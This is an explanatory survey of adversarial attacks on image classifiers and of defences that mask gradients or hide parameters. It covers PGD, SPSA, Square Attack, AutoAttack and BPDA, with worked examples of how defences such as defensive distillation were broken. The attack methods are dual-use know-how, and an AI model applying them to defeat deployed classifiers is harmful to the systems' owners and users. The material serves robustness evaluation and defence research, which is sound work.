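# Defences that hide gradients or parameters from attackers: how they were broken and when they are hard to approximate

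## Adversarial examples, gradients and what the attacker is allowed to know

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), is a photograph of a panda with a faint pattern of noise added. People still see a panda, but an image classifier (a model that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes) labels it a gibbon with high confidence. The name comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which also reported that an example made against one network often fools another, even one trained on different data. Researchers are still working out why networks can be fooled this way. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) studies the problem theoretically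 for convolutional networks, a common type in image recognition.

Most attacks work out how to change an image by following the gradient, which gives how much the model's error rises or falls when each pixel changes slightly. Some defences therefore try to deny the attacker this gradient by inserting steps that have no derivative, drawing random numbers, running very long computations, or keeping a key or some of the model's layers secret. These defences are hard to judge because a model can become harder to attack with the usual tools and still make every mistake it made before.

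### The budget and the score

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as a changed image $x'$ that is close to the original $x$ under some measure of distance and that the classifier labels incorrectly.

The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ limits how far an adversarial example can be from the original input, as measured by a chosen norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, a common $\ell_\infty$ budget for CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour photographs in ten classes) is 0.031, which lets the attacker shift every value by 8 of 256 brightness levels. Budgets in different norms are not directly comparable. An attacker who uses that whole budget on all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image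 makes a change with an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.7. Much smaller changes can be enough to fool a classifier. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made a large image classifier output any label they chose by flipping only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Any measured figure is an upper bound on the true one, since a better attack might succeed where this one failed. A high score can therefore mean either that the model is robust or that the attack was poor. The alternative is to prove a lower bound, which Carlini and Wagner describe as sound but much harder in practice.

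### How the standard attack uses the gradient

An attacker searches within the budget for the change to the input that makes the loss $L$ largest, where $L$ is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label $y$. Trying every change is infeasible, because even if each value in a CIFAR-10 image could only go up or down by $\varepsilon$, there would be $2^{3072}$ combinations.

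Projected gradient descent, or PGD, replaces that search with a series of small steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update essentially as follows:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function reduces each entry of the gradient to +1, −1 or 0, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the permitted changes, and $\Pi$ projects the result back into it. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, that means clipping each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. Attackers usually start from a random point inside the budget and repeat the run several times, in case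 one run gets stuck.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack from Goodfellow and colleagues that needs less computation, takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original image. They argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. For a linear score $w \cdot x$, moving each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. Each pixel contributes very little, but the total can be large because an image has thousands of pixels.

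Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would do much better, which made PGD a natural test of robustness. But the conjecture covers only attackers who use gradients, and a model with useless gradients resists all of them even if it misclassifies inputs close to its test images.

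### The chain rule for a defended classifier

Many defences put an extra step $g$, for instance a filter that removes noise, in front of an existing classifier $f$. The protected model then computes $f(g(x))$. The forward pass runs it in the ordinary direction: $g$ turns the image $x$ into $z = g(x)$, $f$ turns $z$ into class probabilities, and the loss compares these with the correct label. The backward pass starts at the loss and works back to the pixels, using values that the forward pass left in memory. By the chain rule, the result is

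$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)), y) = J_g(x)^{\top}\;\nabla_z L(f(z), y)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

The first factor is the Jacobian of $g$, the table of partial derivatives $\partial g_i / \partial x_j$, which records how much each output value of the filter changes as each input pixel changes. The second is the classifier's gradient, taken at the filtered image rather than the original. For a CIFAR-10 image, the Jacobian has more than nine million entries. Automatic differentiation software multiplies backwards through $g$ one operation at a time instead of building the whole table, so each operation has to supply a usable derivative. If the Jacobian is zero, the product is zero too, whatever the classifier's gradient is.

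### A zero gradient beside an adversarial example

In a simple example, the image is one pixel with a value between 0 and 1. The defence $g$ rounds this value to the nearest tenth. The classifier assigns class A to values below 0.5 and class B to values of 0.5 or above.

A pixel at 0.43 rounds to 0.4, which is class A. Pixels at 0.429 and 0.431 also round to 0.4, so the derivative of $g$ at 0.43 is zero. The chain rule multiplies the classifier's slope by that zero, so the gradient and its sign are also zero, and PGD starting from this pixel stays at 0.43 however many steps it runs. But raising the pixel by 0.03 to 0.46 makes it round to 0.5, which is class B. An evaluator who relied on this attack with a budget of 0.03 would therefore wrongly score the input as robust.

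The rounding has made this pixel easier to flip. Without it, the value would have to rise by 0.07 to reach 0.5, but with it, a rise of 0.02 to 0.45 is enough. The attack would probably succeed after a few random starts, since about one in six of the permitted values already rounds up to 0.5. Random starts are no longer enough when there are thousands of pixels, so hiding the gradient does make the attack harder, but it does not remove the adversarial example.

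OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) makes the same point with a whole classifier. Suppose a model that used to output "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" now outputs only "airplane". Tiny changes to the image no longer change the output, so there is no gradient to follow. But the model still mistakes the same images for cats as it did before.

### Three causes of obfuscated gradients

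Gradient masking is any effect, intended or not, that leaves a model without gradients useful for an attack. Athalye and colleagues reserve the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that necessarily results from a defence's design, and they found three causes.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, and the rounding step is a simple example. Numerical instability can also cause them, as can a chain of differentiable operations whose gradient sends the search in a useless direction.

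Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time, either in the network or in a random transformation of the input. Each run then gives a different gradient, so an attacker who uses the gradient from only one run misjudges the direction that works on average.

Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence feeds its output back into itself many times, which in effect makes it a very deep network. The backward pass multiplies the gradient by one Jacobian per round. Over 100 rounds, a gradient scaled by 0.8 each time shrinks to about two ten-billionths of its original size, while one scaled by 1.2 grows by a factor of about 80 million.

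Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference whose creators claimed white-box robustness without proving it mathematically. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. Gradient masking can be subtler outside this group, since training alone may produce it. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree.

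### Hiding the parameters instead

In all three cases the attacker still has the complete model, so they can run it forward and read every intermediate value. They can also replace the step that obstructs the gradient with a smoother one during the backward pass (backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA), or average gradients over the random draws (expectation over transformation, or EOT).

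Hiding parameters takes more away from the attacker than hiding gradients does. If $g$ depends on a secret key or secret weights, the attacker cannot compute $g(x)$. They therefore cannot run the forward pass on their own machine, and they have no point $z$ at which to take the classifier's gradient and no known function to approximate. In some settings they can still observe outputs and fit a model to them, for example when a phone runs the hidden layers for its owner inside an enclave, a protected area of the processor. Without such access, the attacker has to work from a guess.

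*Detecting Adversarial Examples via Key-based Network* (2018) distinguishes its secret-based defence from gradient masking. It assumes an attacker who knows the network's structure and all its parameters except those of one keyed layer. It argues that gradient masking leaves the sensitive directions in place for a black-box attack to discover, whereas an attacker without the key cannot know exactly where they lie. The claim about gradient masking is right, but the claim about the key concerns only what the attacker knows. Small changes that fool the keyed network may still exist, and the protection lasts only until somebody finds them another way or gets the key.

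So a claim about such a defence means little unless it states what the attacker is assumed to know. Security engineers follow Kerckhoffs's principle (1883) and assume that the opponent knows how the system works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies this principle to defences against adversarial examples. A defender may keep a limited amount of information secret, provided that an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system, but may not rely on keeping the algorithm secret. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input are an acceptable secret if the attacker knows their distribution.

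| | White-box attacker | Restricted white-box attacker | Black-box attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Knows it | Knows it, apart from the named secret | Does not know it |
| Weights | Knows them | Knows them, apart from the named secret | Does not know them |
| How the defence works | Knows it | Knows it | Has no inside view, but a careful evaluator assumes this knowledge |
| Key or contents of hidden layers | Knows them | Does not know them | Does not know them |
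| Random numbers drawn at test time | Knows only their distribution | Knows only their distribution | Does not know them |
| Outputs for chosen inputs | Can compute them | Depends on the setting | Sees probabilities, only the top label, or nothing |

Sources define these terms differently. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes the training data in what a white-box attacker knows, and calls everything between white-box and black-box "gray-box". That label covers both an attacker who knows the architecture but none of the weights and a much stronger one who lacks only a key. "Restricted white-box" is a narrower term, and a defender who uses it must specify what is secret.

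### Defensive distillation

One early defence contained no random step and no secret, and for a while it seemed to work. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed defensive distillation, which changes only how the network learns. A classifier's last layer, the softmax, turns raw scores $z_i$ (the logits) into probabilities. Distillation adds a temperature $T$:

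$$\mathrm{softmax}(z, T)_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A high temperature spreads the probabilities out. The defender trains a first network at, say, $T = 100$, records its probabilities for every training image, and trains a second network of the same size on those probabilities, again at $T = 100$. At test time the second network runs at $T = 1$.

Defensive distillation reduced the success rate of the attack its designers used from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Gradients shrank by a factor of up to $10^{30}$, which the designers took as a sign that the model had become less sensitive to its input. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that the defence also stopped FGSM.

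That same month Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, gave a more mundane explanation. During training the softmax divides the logits by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. At test time the division is removed, but the logits stay large. The absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in the distilled one. If the top two logits differ by 5 in an ordinary network, they differ by about 500 in the distilled one, which gives the runner-up a probability near $10^{-217}$. A 32-bit floating-point number cannot represent positive values much below $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero, and the gradient becomes zero too.

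Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by dividing the logits by $T$ again before computing the gradient and slightly changing how the attack picks pixels. It then made the distilled network classify 96.4% of images as a digit of the attacker's choosing, changing 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time with 45 pixels, though Carlini and Wagner concede that the comparison is not quite fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

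Carlini and Wagner's second paper that summer used stronger attacks on distilled networks, which succeeded on every image they tried from both datasets, in three different norms. In the original evaluation of distillation, attack success on MNIST had dropped from 91% at temperature $T = 1$ to 0.5% at $T = 100$. With their new $\ell_2$ attack, Carlini and Wagner found essentially no relation between the temperature and the size of the change an attacker needed (a correlation of −0.05). They could not explain why dividing the logits by $T$ failed to make FGSM effective against distilled networks.

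Papernot's own group had meanwhile found a way around the defence without access to the model's gradients. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) assumes an attacker who sees only the label that a remote model assigns to each input. The attacker collects labels for a small set of images, trains a substitute model on them, uses the substitute to choose more images to submit, and repeats. The attacker then computes adversarial examples on the substitute and sends them to the target. A model hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of them. FGSM failed against a distilled network when the group computed it on that network, but succeeded at every temperature they tried when they computed it on the substitute, presumably because the substitute had not been distilled and its gradients were intact.

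In this paper, Papernot and colleagues introduced the term gradient masking for techniques that build a model that "does not have useful gradients", such as using a nearest-neighbour classifier instead of a neural network. They ran the same test on networks that had trained on adversarial examples. A network trained with changes of size 0.15 looked strong under direct attack at size 0.3, where only 10.12% of the examples fooled it, but examples made on a substitute model fooled it 38.54% of the time. For a network trained with changes of size 0.3, the success rate of examples from the substitute was only 1.31%. All of these figures come from one-step attacks, so the 1.31% rate does not establish how well that network would resist PGD.

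## Checking whether a defence only hides the gradient

Papernot and colleagues detected gradient masking when their attack, built on a substitute model, succeeded more often than a direct attack on the same network. Athalye and colleagues list five results of this kind that should not occur if the gradient attack is working.

- One-step attacks beat iterative ones. Many small steps should find at least as high a loss as one large step. If they do worse, the iterative attack has probably become stuck at a local peak of the loss near the original image, which the large step jumps over.
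- Black-box attacks beat white-box ones. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the extra knowledge should never hurt. If it does, the gradient is misleading the attack.
- Unlimited perturbations fall short of 100% success. With no limit, the attacker can replace the image with a picture of something else, so robust accuracy has to reach zero.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. Even 100,000 random points within the budget should not turn up what the gradient failed to find. For a linear score with 3,072 equal weights, a change with random signs typically moves the score 55 times less than a change that follows the gradient's signs, and the best of 100,000 random changes still moves it less than a tenth as far.
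- A larger budget does not help. Every change that a small budget permits is also available under a larger one, so success should rise with the budget, and rise a lot if the budget does.

Any of these results means the attack is failing, though the cause may be a bug or a badly chosen step size rather than the defence. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case of gradient masking. They also noted that Mądry and colleagues had run all five tests on adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples recomputed as the model changes. Adversarial training was one of two defences in Athalye and colleagues' study that did not obfuscate gradients.

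### Attacks that need no gradient

Several of these comparisons require an attack that works from the model's outputs alone. One approach is to estimate the gradient by nudging a single pixel value up and down, recording how the loss changes, and moving on to the next value. That takes two queries per value, or 6,144 for one CIFAR-10 image. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) nudges all the values at once. It needs two queries per estimate whatever the size of the image, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. The attack in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) repeats four steps:

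1. Draw $n$ random vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$ in which every entry is +1 or −1.
2. For each vector, run the model at $x + \delta v_j$ and at $x - \delta v_j$, where $\delta$ is a small distance, and divide the difference in loss by $2\delta$. This gives the slope of the loss along $v_j$.
3. Multiply each slope by its vector and average the results.
4. Move the image a step along this average, project it back into the budget, and start again.

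The estimate of the gradient is therefore

$$\hat{g}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{L(x+\delta v_j, y) - L(x-\delta v_j, y)}{2\delta}\, v_j$$

If the loss is nearly linear around $x$, with gradient $g$, the slope along $v$ is $\sum_k g_k v_k$. Multiplying it by $v_i$ gives $g_i$ plus a leftover term for every other pixel value. Each leftover term is as likely to be positive as negative, so they cancel on average, but with few vectors the remaining noise is much larger than the signal. For an image with $D$ values and an average over $n$ vectors, the noise in each entry is about $\sqrt{D/n}$ times the size of a typical gradient entry.

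SPSA can also detect a slope across a flat step if $\delta$ is large enough. In the earlier example of a pixel at 0.43 and a filter that rounds to the nearest tenth, the true gradient is zero. With $\delta = 0.03$, SPSA probes 0.46 and 0.40, which round to 0.5 and 0.4, so it detects the slope. With $\delta = 0.01$, both probes round to 0.4 and the estimate is zero.

*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) applies the check to an adversarially trained model with sound gradients. The SPSA attack used 40 steps and a batch of 8,192 vectors, which comes to hundreds of thousands of queries per image. Robust accuracy was 64.9% under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD, and SPSA rarely outperformed PGD on an individual image.

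Square Attack, which Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2020, uses random search instead of estimating a gradient. Its $\ell_\infty$ version first covers the image with vertical stripes, each of which shifts the colour values by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$. It then picks a square at a random position, sets the change inside it to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ for each colour channel, and queries the model. If the correct class's score has fallen relative to the others, the attack keeps the new square; otherwise it restores the old values. The squares shrink as the search goes on, so later queries make finer changes.

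Both methods need outputs that change when the image changes slightly. A model that returns only a label, such as "airplane", gives them almost nothing to compare, so an attacker has to use a substitute model or an attack that needs only labels.

### What AutoAttack's four parts add

Croce and Hein combined gradient and gradient-free attacks in AutoAttack (2020), which has since become a standard benchmark. It counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail, and the evaluator does not have to tune them.

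The first, APGD-CE, is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with large steps, and when progress stalls it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. Its loss is cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers.

APGD-DLR runs the same search on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

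Here $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged, so this loss still has a usable gradient on a defensively distilled network, where the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero.

The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses into another class, instead of the highest loss within a fixed limit on the size of the change. The fourth, Square Attack, still works when the other three fail because they lack a good gradient.

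According to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models. In all but one case, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

### Masking that training produces by accident

One training method that sometimes masks gradients is TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. It minimises

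$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\left(f(x), f(x')\right)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the clean image. The second, weighted by $\beta$, is the largest difference, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the model's output on the clean image and its output on any permitted altered version $x'$. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained models on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, and found that two runs with identical settings but different random seeds could differ sharply. The table gives the accuracy of two such runs in per cent.

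| | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four AutoAttack parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular run | 53.6 | 24.4 | 23.9 | 21.3 | 21.7 | 24.3 | 20.3 |
| Unstable run | 55.9 | 28.7 | 19.2 | 18.9 | 19.2 | 12.2 | 10.4 |

Choosing between these models by PGD score would favour the unstable one, which is only half as robust as the regular one under AutoAttack. Square Attack, the black-box part of AutoAttack, was the weakest of the four parts in the regular run but by far the strongest in the unstable run, which is a warning sign that the gradient is hidden.

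Li and colleagues then repeated the training ten times at each of several settings, counting a run as unstable if its accuracy was at least eight points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. With $\beta = 1$, every run was unstable. With $\beta = 3$ and a learning rate of 0.1, all ten runs were unstable at a batch size of 128, seven at 256 and none at 512. With $\beta = 6$, at most one run in ten was unstable at any setting.

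They traced the problem to the second term of the loss, which rewards the model for giving the same output on clean and attacked images, whether or not that output is correct. The model can achieve this by making the training attack fail. In some epochs of the unstable run, accuracy on attacked training images rose above accuracy on clean ones. Some runs later recovered without intervention, so an evaluator's conclusion can depend on which checkpoint they test.

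### A strong and a weak use of SPSA

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, used SPSA to check a family of models called kernel machines. These models classify an input by its similarity to each training example, as measured by a function called the kernel. They concluded that kernel machines are more robust than neural networks that have had no adversarial training. Their white-box tests used PGD and APGD-CE but not the other three attacks in AutoAttack, so SPSA was their main check for gradient masking.

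It found masking in one model type, the random-feature classifier for the Laplacian kernel, which approximates the kernel with thousands of random waves. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, one classifier labelled 89.4% of unchanged images correctly. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy fell only to 84.6% under PGD but to 30.1% under SPSA. At 55/255, it still scored 59.4% under PGD but 8.0% under SPSA, which is worse than guessing among ten classes. These figures come from one random seed, but the same masking appeared in further runs on three datasets.

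Yadav and colleagues blame the Laplacian version's distribution of wave frequencies, which includes some very high ones. A wave of height $a$ and frequency $\omega$ can have a slope as steep as $a\omega$, so a few high-frequency waves can dominate the gradient even though they barely change the output a short distance away. SPSA measures the change over a distance of $2\delta$, so such a wave can add at most $a/\delta$ to the slope it measures. With the Gaussian kernel, whose frequencies are less extreme, PGD was the stronger attack, as expected. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, accuracy at 8/255 was 42.9% under PGD and 49.2% under SPSA.

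SPSA was also weaker than PGD on every other model type, and Yadav and colleagues concluded that none of those models masks its gradients. The evidence for this is weaker because they averaged only 16 vectors per step, or 32 for one group of models. Their images have 784 pixels, so with 16 vectors the noise in each entry of the estimate is about seven times the size of a typical gradient entry. With 8,192 vectors and a CIFAR-10 image, it would be about 0.6 times that size. An attack this weak could lose to PGD even on a model with partly masked gradients. For one of these models, a support vector machine with the Laplacian kernel, the PGD result is better evidence. PGD cut accuracy on Fashion-MNIST to 4.5% at 40/255, where SPSA left 40.5%, so the model's gradients were clearly usable at that budget.

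### A defence that passed all five tests

Gradients may still be masked when none of the five warning signs appears, but by 2022 researchers had begun to treat passing this checklist as proof that a defence did not rely on obfuscated gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that did this and gives a counterexample.

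Their counterexample is Parametric Noise Injection, a 2019 defence that adds random noise to a network's weights or layer outputs and learns the strength of the noise during training. Its designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues did not repeat those tests. They used adversarial training to train a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on 100 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection, once without the noise and once with each of five versions of it. They then attacked every model using ten-step PGD with five restarts, first with ordinary gradients and then with EOT, averaging the gradient over 25 draws of the noise.

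At a budget of 4/255, the network without noise kept 50.9% accuracy under PGD. The default version of the defence kept 60.6%, an apparent gain of almost ten points. Under PGD with EOT it kept only 44.5%, so the noise had made the network slightly less robust. The other versions also fell below the network without noise. The same happened with every version that Popovic and colleagues added to a transformer, a different type of network, and tested on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The remaining robustness came from the adversarial training.

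The checklist did not flag this because the noise weakened the attacks without stopping them. A gradient from a single draw of the noise still points roughly the right way, so ten steps were more effective than one. The default version scored 71.2% under the one-step attack and 60.6% under ten-step PGD. Black-box attacks don't give a clean comparison either, because the noise also disturbs their queries. Since the checklist compares attacks with one another, it can fail to flag a defence that weakens all of them. Comparing the model with and without the defence, under an attack that accounts for the noise, avoids this problem.

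Popovic and colleagues recommended adding EOT to the checklist, while warning that even this would not catch every case.

### Measuring masking by degree

Some researchers have proposed replacing the yes-or-no signs with measurements. A few weeks before Popovic and colleagues' paper, *Measuring the False Sense of Security* objected that checklists are opaque because they give no information about the shape of the loss around an image. It suggested several metrics that take little compute instead.

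Li and colleagues used one called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which other researchers had introduced in 2019. After $k$ steps of an attack, it is

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k) = \max_{x'} \left\langle x' - x^k,\; \nabla_x L(x^k) \right\rangle$$

where $x'$ ranges over every image within the budget. The result is the amount by which the loss would still rise if it continued in a straight line to the best permitted point. A value near zero means that the attack has nothing left to gain by following the gradient, and a large value means that it has not converged. In the unstable TRADES run, FOSC jumped within a single epoch while accuracy under PGD barely moved. Li and colleagues used this as an alarm during training and added Gaussian noise to the input images whenever it went off.

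However, FOSC can detect rugged loss surfaces but not flat ones. If the gradient is zero, FOSC is also zero, so an attack on a filter that rounds pixel values would look perfectly converged.

Talluri built FOSC into an automated screening tool and reports that 92% of the configurations it flagged did mask gradients. That figure does not measure how many masked models the tool missed. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of PGD on 3,000 Fashion-MNIST images per model. The loss curves and the agreement between successive gradients were similar across adversarially trained models with substantially different robust accuracy. Such measurements can help show whether an attack is converging, but they cannot replace measuring robust accuracy.

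### Default settings against attacks built for the model

Instead of using a general checklist, researchers can design an attack for the particular defence, as they did when re-examining thirteen defences in 2020. *QShield* (Azimi, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on one model, QShield-Net, which joins an ordinary image classifier to a small simulated quantum circuit. The model adds Gaussian noise to each image and redraws a random projection on every run, so the same image can give different outputs.

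The first evaluation used eight attacks with the default settings of common software libraries. Across three datasets, the four versions of QShield-Net resisted these attacks better than the ordinary classifier in 94 of 96 comparisons. But on MNIST, PGD took ten steps of 2/255, so it could move a pixel by at most 20/255 from its starting point, although the budget allowed 32/255. Square Attack had a tenth of its usual number of queries.

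Azimi and colleagues then derived where randomness entered the model and what the circuit computed, and used this to design 30 attacks. These included gradient attacks of up to 100 steps, with several losses and gradients averaged over at least ten runs, as well as Square Attack with 5,000 queries and examples transferred from copies of the model without its randomness. Under a ten-step attack, one version of the model had scored 25.3% on MNIST, against 11.8% for the ordinary classifier. When an image counted as robust only if every attack failed, the scores were 4.3% and 3.0%. Averaged over its four versions, the model was still ahead of the ordinary classifier by 2.7 points on MNIST, 3.6 on a set of abdominal scans and 7.2 on CIFAR-10, where the perturbation budget was only 2/255.

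Most of the drop came from running the attacks for longer. Averaging gradients over the noise raised PGD's success rate by at most 2.6 points. The randomness hindered Square Attack more, because it keeps or discards each square by comparing single noisy outputs, so it can keep a useless change or discard a good one. It succeeded far more often on copies of the model with the random projection fixed and the noise switched off. An evaluator who ran Square Attack only on the randomised model could therefore have taken its failure as evidence that the defence did not mask gradients.

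The DLR loss works on distilled networks but was much weaker than cross-entropy against QShield-Net, so an evaluator cannot rely on either loss alone.

Part of the advantage survived all 30 attacks, but the quantum circuit did not cause it. Azimi and colleagues retrained the ordinary classifier with the same Gaussian noise, and it was about as robust as QShield-Net on all three datasets. Adversarial training beat QShield-Net by 38 to 87 points. Azimi and colleagues recommend a twelve-item checklist for such hybrid models that includes removing or averaging the randomness, trying several losses, and retraining a comparison model that lacks only the component under test.

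### From symptom to next test

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat iterative ones | The iterative attack is stuck near the original image | Plot the loss at each step, then vary the step size and add random restarts |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box ones | The gradient is zero, missing or misleading | Try the DLR loss, and use BPDA on any step without a useful derivative |
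| Unlimited perturbations leave accuracy above zero | The attack has a bug, or no gradient reaches the pixels | Look for zero or undefined gradients, and repair the attack before trusting any other score |
| Random search finds examples that PGD misses | PGD starts on a flat or very rugged part of the loss | Run Square Attack, and SPSA with thousands of vectors and several values of $\delta$ |
| Accuracy levels off as the budget grows | The steps are too short or too few to use the budget, or the gradient vanishes | Scale the step size with the budget and run at least 100 steps |
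| The same image gets different outputs on repeated runs | The defence draws random numbers | Attack with EOT, and transfer examples from a copy with the randomness fixed |
| Accuracy under PGD is far above accuracy under Square Attack in some training runs only | Training has produced masking by accident | Run all of AutoAttack on several seeds and checkpoints |
| None of the above | The model is robust, or the defence weakens every attack alike | Design an attack for this defence, and compare the model with a copy trained without it |

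## Replacing a step that has no usable gradient

If automatic differentiation returns zero for one step of a defence, an attacker who has the model can replace that step's derivative in the chain rule with the derivative of a function they choose. The attacker then runs PGD as before, with everything else unchanged. Athalye and colleagues introduced this technique, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), in 2018.

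### Treating the step as if it did nothing

A defence that cleans an image before classifying it must keep the image similar to the original, or the classifier would make mistakes on unattacked images. The cleaning step $g$ therefore satisfies $g(x) \approx x$.

The identity, the function that returns its input unchanged, has a very simple Jacobian: the matrix $I$, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each output pixel rises exactly as much as the matching input pixel and ignores all the others. If $g$ is close to the identity, the attacker can use $I$ in place of $J_g(x)$, and the chain rule becomes

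$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)), y) \approx I^{\top}\,\nabla_z L(f(z), y)\Big|_{z=g(x)} = \nabla_z L(f(z), y)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

So the attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the filtered image and applies it directly to the original pixels.

Geoffrey Hinton proposed the same shortcut in a 2012 lecture, for training networks whose units jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) named it the straight-through estimator in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*. The estimator is biased, meaning wrong even on average, but its sign is guaranteed to be right for a single layer of units, though not for more. The $\ell_\infty$ version of PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so errors in size don't affect it. Bengio and his co-authors also tried multiplying the gradient by the slope of a smooth curve that resembles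 the threshold, but passing the gradient through unchanged worked better.

### Two pixels and a rounding filter

Adding a second pixel to the earlier example of a filter that rounds to the nearest tenth is enough to show how the method works. The two pixels have values 0.43 and 0.62. The filter rounds them to $a$ and $b$, and the classifier computes the score $3a - 2b - 0.1$. A positive score means class B, and anything else means class A.

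The filter turns the image into (0.4, 0.6), so the score is $1.2 - 1.2 - 0.1 = -0.1$, which corresponds to class A. As in the one-pixel example, the filter's Jacobian is zero, so PGD does not change the image.

The classifier's own gradient is (3, −2). The identity stand-in passes it back to the pixels unchanged. Its signs are (+, −), so the attacker raises the first pixel by 0.03 and lowers the second by 0.03, which gives (0.46, 0.59). The real filter rounds this to (0.5, 0.6), and the score becomes $1.5 - 1.2 - 0.1 = 0.2$, which is class B.

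The second pixel contributed nothing here, because 0.59 still rounds to 0.6. Over thousands of pixels, these rounding errors average out. If the pixel values are spread evenly between the rounding thresholds, a shift of 0.03 moves about 30% of them across a threshold. Each of those jumps by 0.1, so the average shift after rounding is 0.03, as the identity predicts. Rounding is flat between thresholds, but over many steps its output rises at the same average rate as its input.

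### Using any differentiable stand-in

The identity is no use if the step's output has a different shape from its input, and a poor choice if the step moves pixels around. In the general form of BPDA, the attacker picks any differentiable stand-in function $s$ and follows the direction

$$d(x) = J_s(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z L(f(z), y)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

The attack repeats these steps:

1. Run the real defence on the current image to get $z = g(x)$, then run the classifier on $z$ and compute the loss.
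2. Work backwards through the classifier in the usual way to get the gradient at $z$.
3. Multiply that gradient by the Jacobian of $s$ instead of the Jacobian of $g$. If $s$ is the identity, this changes nothing.
4. Take a PGD step in the resulting direction and project back into the perturbation budget.
5. Run the new image through the real defended model. Stop if the model gets it wrong, and otherwise start again.

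The function $s$ can also replace a layer in the middle of a network. Athalye and colleagues warn that BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary gradient attack, because each update is inexact.

In code, the attacker can make the substitution with one line:

$$\tilde{g}(x) = s(x) + \mathrm{stopgrad}\left(g(x) - s(x)\right)$$

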